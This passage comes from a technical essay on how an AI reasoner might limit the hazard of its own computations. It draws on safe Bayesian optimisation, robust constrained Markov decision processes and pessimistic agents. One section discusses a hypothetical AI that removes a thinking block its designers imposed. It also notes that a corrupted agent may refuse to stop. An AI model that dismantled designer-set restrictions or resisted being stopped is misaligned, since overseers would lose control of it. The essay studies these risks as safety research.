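For hazards, lower is better, so the test in step 2 changes sign. A new computation qualifies if the upper bound on a known computation's hazard, plus *L* times the distance between the two, is at most 0.00025. Suppose B and C are one unit apart and *L* is 0.0001. B's initial bound of 0.0002 gives C a bound of 0.0003, which is too high. If running B lowered its bound to 0.0001, C's bound would fall to 0.0002, as in the example.

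A single harmless run of B could not justify lowering its estimated hazard from 0.0002 to 0.0001. The probability of a harmless run is 0.9998 at the higher hazard and 0.9999 at the lower, so the result barely favours one figure over the other. The agent would need a very large number of harmless runs or a more informative measurement. SafeOpt gets such a measurement from every trial, because discomfort rises before a treatment does damage. The same approach would work for dangerous thoughts only if they gave a similar warning, such as a small and reversible shift in the agent's preferences, and nothing guarantees that they would.

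### What the theorem promises

SafeOpt lets the user choose δ, the maximum acceptable probability of failure. If its assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and converges to the best setting it can reach by safe steps. It may never find a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

The theorem assumes that the initial settings are safe, that the user knows a valid *L*, and that the noise rarely takes extreme values, on a scale *R* that the user also knows. The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which gives each setting an expected score and a standard deviation. The theorem also assumes that this model can represent the true function and that the user knows an upper limit *M* on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that are bigger or vary more sharply.

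These quantities determine the width of the bounds. The lower and upper bounds are the expected score minus and plus β standard deviations, and a common choice is

β = *M* + *R* √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where γ is the most information that the trials so far could have provided. The second term allows for noise. The first allows for how much the function could vary between the settings tried, which the data alone cannot reveal.

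For hazardous thoughts, the choice of δ matters as much as the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues use 0.01 in their experiments. Suppose that when the bounds fail, the computations they wrongly certify have an average hazard of 0.04, the figure used earlier for a flawed safety argument. A 1% chance of failure then adds as much as 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 to the hazard of each certified computation, which is more than the threshold. Keeping this addition below a tenth of the threshold would require a δ of about 0.0006.

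### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues report that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical β with a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. With such a constant, the guarantee no longer holds. To find out whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function.

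| Version | Runs that could not start exploring | Runs with a safety violation, average | Runs with a safety violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| *M* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| *M* = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| *M* = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

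With *M* at 2.5 instead of 10, each bound is 7.5 standard deviations closer to the expected score than it should be. On the worst function, the algorithm tried an unsafe setting in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, although the theorem would have allowed about 100. The average rate over all the functions was below 1%, so someone who tested the algorithm on a few typical functions might not have noticed the problem.

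Choosing a very high *M* to be careful can prevent exploration. At twice the correct value, the bounds were so wide that two thirds of the runs never began to explore, and even at the correct value 30% never did. Similarly, an over-cautious reasoner with a threshold of 0.0001 would find that none of the three computations qualified, and would stop with a gain of 0.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a valid *M* from realistic knowledge of a problem. Their solution is LoSBO, in the last row of the table, which removes *M* from the safety test. It uses only *L* and a limit *E* on the size of the noise. After a trial at *x* with the measured score *y*, it certifies *x′* if

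*y* − *E* − *L* × d(*x*, *x′*) ≥ threshold.

The true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and the score at *x′* can be lower than that by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*. So if *L* and *E* are valid, every setting LoSBO tries is certain to be safe. The statistical model now only guides the search, so errors in it can waste trials but cannot make LoSBO try an unsafe setting. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proven guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable setting, but it found better settings than SafeOpt in these experiments.

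Other researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) presents a safe optimisation algorithm that does not require the norm in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm of this kind. The second paper also points out that users of LoSBO do not know *L* or the noise limit either, and that estimating *L* is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues had already noted that estimating *L* is circular, because it requires trials that must themselves be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm, nobody can at present ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

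Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, observe that safe exploration is impossible without any prior knowledge, for example if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. In that case, no number of harmless trials is evidence of whether the next one will be harmless.

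If *L* is only somewhat too low, the damage is limited. If the true *L* in the example were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, C's hazard could be as high as 0.0003, slightly over the threshold. An abrupt jump in hazard has no such limit, and hazards from an adversary are likely to be abrupt. Often one exact input triggers a software flaw, while almost identical inputs are harmless. The statement in the Coral thought experiment could work the same way, and an adversary who knew the agent's measure of distance would look for a dangerous thought close to many safe ones.

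Smoothness is more plausible for simulations of people. Designers could order simulations by level of detail and start with crude ones. If the capacity to suffer grows gradually with detail, slightly more detail should add only slightly more hazard. But that capacity might instead appear suddenly at some level of detail. The agent could not tell which pattern holds from its own trials, because it has no instrument that measures suffering.

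### Whether stopping is a safe return

A step can be harmless in itself and still lead somewhere the agent cannot leave safely. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) notes that most exploration algorithms assume an agent can eventually recover from any mistake, which is not true of a helicopter that crashes. The paper therefore defines a policy as safe at level *p* if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting state with a probability of at least *p*. This probability takes into account the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

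If failing to return is the only harm, a level of 0.9995 is the same as a limit of 0.0005 on the probability of harm. The new requirement is that the agent must have a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel show that it is not enough for a way back to exist. In one of their examples, the agent is unsure which of two environments it is in. Each has a different route home, so the agent doesn't know which to take. A reasoner might likewise know that some correction would repair its damaged beliefs without knowing which one.

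They also show that safety is a property of whole policies. In another example, two policies start with the same action, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. A list of certified computations can therefore mislead an agent about what happens when it runs them in a certain order or repeatedly.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the safety requirement with a stricter one that is easier to check. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for getting home from each state. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process to choose the most informative exploration that keeps the chance of getting home high enough. The resulting policy is safe if the agent's beliefs about its environment are right, but it may explore less than it safely could.

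In the metalevel decision process, the agent can stop from any state of belief, but stopping is not always safe. Similarly, a helicopter pilot can switch off the motor at any time, but doing so too high up would cause a crash. Novices therefore stay low enough to land safely if the motor is switched off.

When an agent stops a computation, it acts on its current beliefs and goals. If the computation has corrupted them, the damage begins then. Stopping is a safe return if what happens next does not depend on anything the computation could have changed. To ensure this, the designers could specify a default action in advance, or a separate system could restore a copy of the agent saved before the computation. That system should also be able to stop the agent, because a corrupted agent may not choose to stop.

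Some harms cannot be reversed. Stopping a simulation of someone in pain, for example, does not undo the pain. If the simulation is a person, ending it might be a second harm, comparable to killing. Stopping early could also mean choosing the wrong treatment for the patient who is struggling to breathe.

Turchetta and colleagues combine returnability with SafeOpt in an algorithm called SafeMDP, which they demonstrate with a rover exploring unknown terrain. Before the rover visits a new state, the state has to pass three tests:

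- The measurements so far show with high probability that it is safe.
- The rover can reach it from the states already in its safe set.
- The rover can get back to those states without passing through an unsafe one.

With high probability, SafeMDP explores everything that the rover can reach safely, up to the precision of its measurements, and never gets stuck. But the proof assumes that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it. A reasoner doesn't know what it will believe after a computation. If it did, it would have no reason to run the computation. It could still apply the third test by checking that it could return from every possible result, but then a single possible result that it couldn't return from would rule out the computation.

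### Dividing effort between planning and proving safety

Certification takes computation that the agent could otherwise use to improve its decision. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) studies this trade-off in planners that must choose each move before a deadline. Such a planner cannot search all the way to its goal before it moves, so it may enter a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. For example, a car that is too close to a wall to stop in time is already in a dead end before it crashes.

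Their algorithm, SafeRTS, relies on the user to mark some states as safe, such as those in which the car is standing still. It alternates between two searches. The first looks for the most promising route, initially examining ten states. The second uses up to the same effort to try to prove that the best state found leads to a safe one. The limit returns to ten states if the proof succeeds and doubles if it fails. At the deadline, the planner follows the most promising route on which it has proved a state safe. If it has no such proof, it stays where it is if possible.

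Cserna and colleagues tested this on simulated racetracks and on a grid full of moving obstacles. A standard planner crashed in some runs even when it could examine 1,000 states per move. A simpler version that noted safe states only when it happened to come across them crashed less often but was still unreliable. SafeRTS never failed in their experiments, and it reached the goal faster than the other real-time methods. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) revised the method in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* and proved that the new version performs at least as well.

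The simpler version's failure suggests that a reasoner that certifies computations only when the evidence happens to turn up may not be safe enough. SafeRTS also attempts proofs only for states that look worth reaching. In the three-computation example, an agent would first try to certify A, which offers the most gain. Unless it limited this effort as SafeRTS does, it would spend time on a few failed attempts without learning anything about B.

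Cserna and colleagues prove that no planner can be safe everywhere. In their proof, a path forks into one branch that leads to the goal and another that leads to a dead end. If the planner can examine *k* states before it has to choose, the first *k* + 1 states on both branches look identical, so it can't tell which branch leads to the goal. A reasoner that can stop safely doesn't have to choose, but if it stops, it gives up whatever it would have gained at the goal.

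All of this assumes that searching for a proof is harmless. Imagining a crash does not damage a car, but examining where a hazardous thought leads might itself be the dangerous step.

### Tests that can only err on the side of caution

An agent could instead certify a computation by examining its structure before running it. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposes such a test for the hazard of creating minds. An AI seeking the most accurate model of human behaviour may settle on simulations so detailed that they are people. It might also consider a vast number of such models and delete each one as the evidence counts against it, which Yudkowsky compares to killing on an enormous scale.

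His proposed test, a nonperson predicate, returns 1 for every computation that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a result of 0 proves that the computation is not a person. The test may reject any number of harmless computations as long as it never accepts a harmful one. Its designers would need to understand consciousness only well enough to recognise some things that lack it.

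No program can determine for every program whether it will ever halt, and the same may be true of whether a program contains a person. But a certification test doesn't have to decide every case if it can reject programs it cannot analyse. It could accept only programs simple enough to understand completely.

The hard part is making the test useful. *Nonperson predicate*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, points out that a test that accepted only rocks would never make a harmful mistake, but a useful test has to accept enough computations to build a capable AI from. The page also warns that an AI under pressure to model people accurately would tend to find flaws in the test. This is the optimizer's curse again, because among the computations that pass, those that predict people best are the most likely to have passed by mistake.

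Yudkowsky suggests using several predicates and accepting a computation if any of them returns 0. This is safe if no predicate ever accepts a harmful computation, but if each of ten predicates had a 0.0001 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did could be as high as 0.001. Requiring two independent predicates to agree would be safer, but the agent would reject more harmless computations.

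He acknowledged that he had only trivial predicates of this kind, so the proposal is a specification for a test and not yet a method. Unlike SafeOpt, it does not require the agent to run anything risky to learn what is safe, or to assume that similar computations have similar hazards. It does require a theory of which structures are harmless. A commenter on the post also distinguished between considering a hypothesis and running it. An AI could still reason about the abstract properties of a model it was not allowed to simulate, provided that this reasoning also passed the test.

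### Forbidding a whole topic

A simpler measure, known as epistemic exclusion, is to forbid an AI to think about a topic at all. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, proposes this for alien civilisations that might contain superintelligent machines. Modelling such a civilisation could expose the AI to manipulation by a simulated opponent or create minds that suffer, as with the simulations discussed earlier. The AI could also give in to blackmail, or come to believe that it is living in a simulation run by such a machine.

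The argument for a ban is that it would rule out almost no useful work, since no known task for a limited AI requires it to think about distant superintelligences. The agent also needs no hazard estimate. In the three-computation example, banning A gives the same result as never certifying it. But the designers have to identify the dangerous topic in advance, and the ban doesn't protect against topics they overlook. The ban also has to hold when ordinary curiosity leads the AI to the forbidden subject, as would naturally happen if it wondered why astronomers have found no signs of alien life.

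In a reply on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he is not concerned about the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence. He thinks it would matter only if AI development were so slow that speculating about aliens was the best way to make progress. More importantly, he expects any AI with enough computing power for such a simulation to already be thinking about how to think. The question would then be whether the AI was well calibrated about its own robustness, a problem he believes designers have to solve anyway. He also worries that strange-sounding warnings make it harder to take other warnings about AI seriously.

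Yudkowsky answers that he has in mind an AI that is powerful but deliberately holds back. If it contained a smaller, hostile mind that did not hold back, the smaller mind might win. He agrees that the scenario is not one to lead with when talking to sceptics.

Christiano's point is strong, because a well-calibrated agent could protect itself against dangers its designers never thought of. But calibration is very hard to verify for rare and irreversible harms. If an agent is calibrated, about one in 10,000 of the thoughts to which it assigns a hazard of 0.0001 will do serious harm. Checking this directly would require tens of thousands of such thoughts and several disasters. Good calibration on everyday questions is some evidence that the agent is also calibrated on rare harms, but an adversary would look for cases where it is overconfident. Until designers have a better test, banning a topic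 the agent does not need seems a reasonable precaution.

Another objection is that the ban might not last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI that shares its designers' values and notices a strange block in its own thinking. The block looks like a well-meant precaution, but hostile outsiders posing as the designers might have put it there. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. The post calls such exclusions "metastable", meaning that they hold for a while and then give way. It recommends making the AI able to resist manipulation, though its author admits to having no idea how.

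The story has a gap, because the AI must already be thinking about distant superintelligences to suspect them of planting the block, and a working block would prevent that. The objection still has force without the superintelligences, because an agent that routinely repaired faults in its own reasoning might remove the block without knowing what it was for. Designers could explain the block's purpose in general terms or enforce it from outside the agent, but neither would convince an agent with good reason to distrust them. The post also acknowledges that it offers only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

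### The regress of safety checks

Each of these rules needs a test of whether a thought is safe, and running that test is itself a computation. To enforce a ban on a topic, for example, a filter has to recognise thoughts about that topic. Bogdan Butnaru makes this point about nonperson predicates in an online comment, saying that the test must not create and harm a mind while evaluating a program. The most obvious way to find out whether a program is a person is to run it and see how it behaves, which is what the test should prevent. A reply under Yudkowsky's post raises the same difficulty for an AI that tries to work out the answer itself, because it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

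If each check needed a check of its own, the agent could never begin. The total hazard might still be small. Suppose that every check carries a tenth of the hazard of whatever it checks. For a computation with hazard *h*, even an endless chain of checks would bring the total to only

*h* + *h*/10 + *h*/100 + … = 1.11*h*

If every check were as dangerous as the computation it checks, the total danger would grow without limit as checks were added. Either way, the agent has finite time, so the chain of checks has to end with one that the agent runs unchecked.

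Turchetta and colleagues describe safe exploration as hopeless unless the agent starts somewhere safe. For a reasoner, the safe starting set has to include a method of certifying other computations. Someone else must have established that this method is safe to run, and the agent must not be able to alter it. A good candidate is a method that only reads the text of a program, as a compiler does when it looks for errors. It takes a predictable amount of time and cannot trigger the program's effects, because it never runs the program. But it has to reject every program it cannot analyse, and those may include most of the useful ones.

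A safe method may not be worth using on every computation. Suppose that only a separate check could lower C's bound to 0.0002, and that the check itself might carry a hazard of 0.0001. With B's 0.0002, the total would be 0.0005, still within the budget. But C and its check together could carry a hazard of 0.0003, an expected loss of 1.5 for a gain of 1. An agent that wanted to be sure its expected gain exceeded its expected loss would run B and skip both C and its check.

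## A budget that holds under every plausible hazard model

An agent that explores safely checks the upper bound on one computation at a time. It could instead apply all its upper bounds to the budget as a whole, keeping its total expected hazard within the limit under every hazard model it finds plausible. These models form its uncertainty set, and a decision process with such a limit is a robust constrained Markov decision process.

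The agent's problem is the same as with an ordinary budget, except for the last few words:

maximise E[U(*b*_stop) − Σ cost(*c*)]

subject to E[Σ h(*b*, *c*)] ≤ 0.0005 for every h in the uncertainty set

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) defines a more general version, in which the agent may also be unsure where its actions lead. The agent judges its objective and each constraint separately, each under the model that is worst for it. These can be different models, which causes much of the difficulty described below. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car on roads of unknown condition, so applying the method to hazardous thoughts is an extension.

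### The example at its upper bounds

In the three-computation example, let the uncertainty set contain every combination of hazards within the plausible ranges. The worst combination for the budget has all three hazards at the top of their ranges, so the agent needs only one constraint:

maximise 10*x*_A + 4*x*_B + *x*_C

subject to 0.01*x*_A + 0.0002*x*_B + 0.0004*x*_C ≤ 0.0005, with each *x* between 0 and 1

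B gains 20,000 per unit of worst-case hazard, C gains 2,500 and A gains 1,000. The agent therefore always runs B, which uses 0.0002 of the budget. The remaining 0.0003 lets it run C with probability 0.75, which leaves nothing for A. The expected gain is 4.75, compared with 9 under the ordinary budget.

The table compares the two policies with running B alone. Net value again assumes a loss of 5,000 per harm.

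| Policy | Gain | Hazard at the estimates | Hazard at the upper bounds | Net value at the estimates | Net value at the upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | 9 | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 6.5 | −14 |
| Robust budget | 4.75 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| B alone | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 3.5 | 3 |

If the hazard estimates are right, the robust policy gives up almost half of the gain and leaves four fifths of the budget unused. It stays within the budget even if the hazards are at their upper bounds, whereas the ordinary policy would then exceed it about nine times over.

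The robust policy also gains more than the 3 available after dividing the budget by ten, because it uses the fact that the agent knows B's hazard to within a factor of two. It also accounts for a possible hazard for C, which dividing the budget did not.

If the hazards are at their upper bounds, though, running C leaves the agent worse off than running B alone, because C's worst-case hazard is twice its break-even hazard. Subtracting expected harm from the gain would prevent this, as it did with the ordinary budget.

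### Letting every step be the worst

The worst model was easy to find because each hazard could take any value in its range, whatever the others were. Uncertainty sets with this property are called rectangular. Most of the literature is about uncertain transitions, where a set is rectangular if the agent's uncertainty about one state and action is independent of its uncertainty about every other:

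𝒫 = 𝒫₁ × 𝒫₂ × 𝒫₃ × …

Each factor contains the plausible distributions over next states for one state-action pair. Kitamura and colleagues credit this definition to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published separately in 2005.

One can picture an adversary who picks the worst distribution from each factor. Because the picks do not affect each other, the agent can plan backwards from the end, as in an ordinary decision process. The lowest worst-case cost from state *s* is

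V(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [cost(*s*, *a*) + γ × max over *p* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*) V(*s′*)]

where γ is the discount on later costs. The inner maximum involves only one step, so the agent never has to search through whole models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a product structure makes the adversary's set of choices much like the agent's own set of policies, which also lets the agent decide separately in each state.

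Without some such structure, even calculating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard in general, as Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the usual method of updating state values until they settle has no counterpart for non-rectangular sets.

Some problems remain hard even with rectangularity, because the agent still has to find the worst distribution in each factor. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) studies sets of distributions that lie within a maximum distance of an estimated distribution. It proves efficient bounds for evaluating a policy when the distance is the largest change in any one probability or the sum of all the changes, and hardness results for some other distances.

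The drawback of rectangularity is that it allows every hazard to be at its upper bound at once. Suppose the agent knows that at most one of its three hazard estimates is wrong, but not which one. The set then has three extreme models, each with one hazard at its upper bound and the other two at their estimates. The best policy runs A with probability 0.04, B with probability 1 and C with probability 0.9, for a gain of 5.3 instead of 4.75.

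The difference grows with the number of computations. Suppose there are 20, each with an estimated hazard of 0.00001 and an upper bound of 0.0001. An agent with a rectangular set can run only five within the budget. If it knows that at most three estimates are wrong, it can run all 20, because the worst total is 3 × 0.0001 + 17 × 0.00001 = 0.00047. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) cites a result by Mannor and others that robust problems remain tractable when the number of deviations along a path is limited in this way.

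Rectangularity also has less strict forms. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in that state. In an r-rectangular set, every transition probability is a weighted mixture of *r* underlying factors, which vary independently. The second form resembles the case of a reasoner whose hazards all come from a few possible flaws, since a computation's hazard would depend on how much each flaw affects it. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two forms, so that transitions can be related across some states but not others.

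The plain rectangular set can be too pessimistic when errors come from many unrelated sources, because such errors rarely all point the same way. But if every estimate relies on the same flawed argument, all the estimates could be too low at once. An adversary who wanted the agent to run dangerous computations would also try to make as many of them as possible look safe. Assuming that only a few estimates can be wrong would leave the agent unprotected in the last two cases.

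### Why a price on hazard can fail

With an ordinary budget, subtracting λ from the reward for each unit of hazard still leaves the agent with an ordinary decision process, because the result is itself a reward.

When transitions are uncertain, the worst model for the objective may differ from the worst model for the constraint. The penalised total then adds the objective under one model to the hazard under another, so it is not the policy's value in any single process. Kitamura and colleagues explain that this rules out both backward planning and linear programming. The main remaining option is to improve a policy in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the penalised total fastest.

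They prove that this can fail even with only two models. In their example, one policy always takes the first action and another always takes the second. For both policies, the first model is worst for the objective and the second is worst for the constraint. Starting from the second policy, a small shift towards the first action lowers the objective cost in the first model and raises the constraint cost in the second by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the method stops, even though switching entirely to the first action would lower the total. With slightly different numbers, any small change makes the total worse. With a discount factor of 0.9, the method can stop at a policy whose penalised cost is at least 1.68 above the minimum, when the objective cost cannot exceed 10.

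In Kitamura and colleagues' example, the agent may not find the policy implied by the Lagrange multiplier even when the multiplier is exactly right. This is a separate problem from the lack of strong duality, where even the best multiplier does not lead to the best policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proposes a method that does not rely on duality.

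### The epigraph method and its correction

Kitamura and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace the price with a target. Their method, which uses what mathematicians call the epigraph form of the problem, treats the objective as one more constraint:

find the lowest *y* such that some policy has worst-case cost ≤ *y* and meets every other constraint

The algorithm guesses a target value *y* and finds the policy whose largest constraint violation is smallest. If that policy violates a constraint, the target cannot be met and the algorithm relaxes it. Otherwise, it tries a stricter target. Each guess halves the remaining range. In the three-computation example, the target is a gain between 0 and 15. No policy can gain 7.5 within the robust budget, but B alone gains more than 3.75. The next targets are 5.625, which is too high, and 4.6875, which is achievable, and the search soon approaches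 4.75.

For each guess, the inner search changes the policy to reduce only the largest violation. It never adds two effects that might cancel, so it seemed to avoid the trap. The paper claimed the first guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained process. It also reported that, on random problems with five constraints, the method found policies that met the limits and did well on the objective, while versions based on a penalty weight sometimes found none that met them.

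The guarantee turned out to be wrong. Its proof assumed that allowing mixtures of the options in a certain set would not change the answer to a minimisation problem. An erratum now attached to the paper gives a simple counterexample. One player tries to minimise *xy* by choosing *y* to be −1 or 1, and a second player then tries to maximise it by choosing *x* between −1 and 1. The result is always 1. If the first player could also choose values in between, they would choose 0, and the result would be 0.

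Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the error can't be repaired in general. They construct a process with three states, two actions and two possible models. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has one of 0.505. Every small change to the second policy makes it worse, so a search that starts there and takes small enough steps never leaves that policy. They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained process is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Determining whether any policy meets all the constraints is just as hard.

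The experiments still suggest that the epigraph method often works, but a safety case could not rely on the guarantee. But the hardness proof uses several constraints, so it does not show how hard the problem is with a single hazard budget. With one budget and a rectangular set, the agent can at least check whether any policy meets the budget, by ignoring reward and planning backwards to find the policy with the lowest worst-case hazard.

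*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) instead adds to the state a quantity that tracks the constraint, much as an agent might carry its remaining budget forward, and plans backwards using worst-case values estimated from samples. To allow for sampling error, it loosens the constraint by a small amount ε for each remaining step. This allowance could matter for irreversible harm. With 50 steps and an ε of 0.00001, it would be 0.0005 at the start, as large as the whole hazard budget, so the designers would have to reduce the budget in advance to compensate.

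### Unknown hazards and unknown consequences

A reasoner can avoid most of these difficulties if it is unsure only about its hazards. Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper shows that small improvements do lead to the best policy when the costs are uncertain but the transitions are known. The hazard budget is even simpler to handle. Making the earlier linear program robust to 1,000 hazard models adds 999 constraints of the same kind, so it stays linear. The models don't need to form a rectangular set.

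This no longer works if the agent is also unsure how its computations will change it. Suppose that running A might move the agent into a damaged state where B's hazard is 0.001 instead of at most 0.0002, and that the agent has only a vague idea of how likely this transition is. One cautious way to keep the problem simple is to add 0.0008 to A's hazard, since that is how far the damage could push B's hazard above its original bound. The linear program then works again, but it may overstate the danger, especially if the agent rarely runs B after A.

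A computation that corrupts the agent is the hardest case, because it can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The extra charge would have to cover the worst behaviour of a corrupted agent in all later deliberations, which would probably rule out any computation with a realistic chance of corrupting the agent.

### Conditional value at risk

A limit on conditional value at risk also protects against errors in the model, but needs only one set of estimates. For a fraction α, the conditional value at risk is roughly the average loss in the worst α of cases, so at α = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth. Investors use it to control rare, severe losses that an overall average would hide.

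Chow and colleagues use an equivalent definition:

CVaR_α(*Z*) = max over weights ξ of E[ξ*Z*], with every ξ between 0 and 1/α and an average weight of 1

Here *Z* is the cost. The weights change the probabilities of the outcomes, but they can't raise any probability to more than 1/α times its original value. The conditional value at risk is therefore the expected cost under the worst model that such weights can produce from the agent's own. An agent that limits it also limits the expected cost under every other such model.

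For a single harm with probability *p* and loss *L*, the worst weights move as much probability as possible to the harm, which gives a hazard of *L* × *p*/α as long as *p* is below α. At α = 0.1, this multiplies each hazard by ten. A's rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the top of its plausible range, and B's rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, five times its upper bound. C's remains zero.

If the inflated hazards must add up to at most 0.0005, the agent always runs C, runs B half the time and never runs A, for a gain of 3. Dividing the budget by ten gives the same policy. Whenever the total probability of any harm is below α, the worst α of cases includes every harmful one, so the conditional value at risk is the expected loss divided by α and gives no extra weight to the largest losses. To give them extra weight, α would have to be smaller than the total hazard, which is only 0.0011 even if the agent runs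 everything.

The multiplier doesn't protect the agent from hazards it has judged impossible, because zero times any α is still zero. With C's hazard at 0.0004 and B's at 0.0002, the policy above has a true hazard of exactly 0.0005, but only by luck. If C's hazard were 0.001, the total would be 0.0011. The designers could give every computation a minimum hazard before applying the multiplier. With a minimum of 0.00004, C's inflated hazard becomes 0.0004. B then offers more gain per unit of hazard than C, so the agent uses the whole budget to run B half the time and gains 2. The protection now depends on the minimum, which someone has to guess.

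When a harm depends on a chain of events, conditional value at risk is less pessimistic than a rectangular set. Chow and colleagues show that it corresponds to an adversary who can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any path is at most 1/α. Suppose a harm requires three events in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, so that its hazard is one in a million. If a rectangular set allows each probability to be ten times higher, the worst-case hazard is 0.001. Under conditional value at risk with α = 0.1, it is only 0.00001, because the three multipliers together can raise the hazard by at most a factor of ten. This underestimates the hazard if all three probabilities come from the same mistaken theory.

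Finding a policy that minimises conditional value at risk over a sequence is awkward because the usual equations for planning backwards fail, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes. This matters little for rare harms, because the agent can use an ordinary hazard budget multiplied by α.

### Acting on the worst hypothesis that is still credible

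So far, the uncertainty set has been given in advance. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that earlier robust methods assume the agent knows roughly how its environment behaves everywhere, including in the failure states it is supposed to avoid. The agent could learn how the environment behaves in those states only by visiting them. Their agent instead derives its uncertainty set from its beliefs.

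The agent begins with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable model it has kept. (This is a maxmin rule applied to a set that changes with the evidence.)

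A small change in β can matter a great deal. Suppose again that A's hazard is 0.01 with probability 5.3% and 0.0005 otherwise. With β = 0.94, the agent keeps only the second model and values A at 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. With β = 0.95, it keeps both and values A at −40.

Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also ask a mentor to act for it. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

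Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event *E* that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect,

P(the agent never causes *E* for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c*_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The proof uses a second model, which is identical to μ until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant *c*_E is the prior probability of this second model divided by w(μ). No evidence before *E* can favour one model over the other, so the agent keeps the second model in its set if β is high enough. Any plan that leads to *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor.

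The theorem is attractive for hazards that nobody has thought of, because neither the agent nor its designers need to know which events are bad. But it requires extreme pessimism. If the second model has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the chance of causing *E* below 0.0005 requires 1 − β to be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means the agent would have to take seriously all but half a billionth of its probability. At that level it would also avoid many harmless novelties, and a reasoner that can't have new thoughts is of little use. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

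The theorem also assumes that the true world-model is in the agent's set. The paper argues that this assumption is mild if the set contains every computable model, but such an agent could not compute its own beliefs in practice. The computation could also be hazardous, because the agent might have to run models containing suffering people or hostile superintelligences to calculate how well each one predicts the evidence. The theorem limits the events that the agent's actions cause, but treats the computation needed to choose those actions as harmless.

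### Bounding the probability of harm directly

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar pessimism to a separate guardrail, which rejects an agent's proposed action if an upper bound on its probability of harm is above a threshold. They compare the method to asking a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their opinions might underestimate the danger. The highest estimate cannot be lower than the right one, but it may come from an expert whom the evidence has discredited, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain credible.

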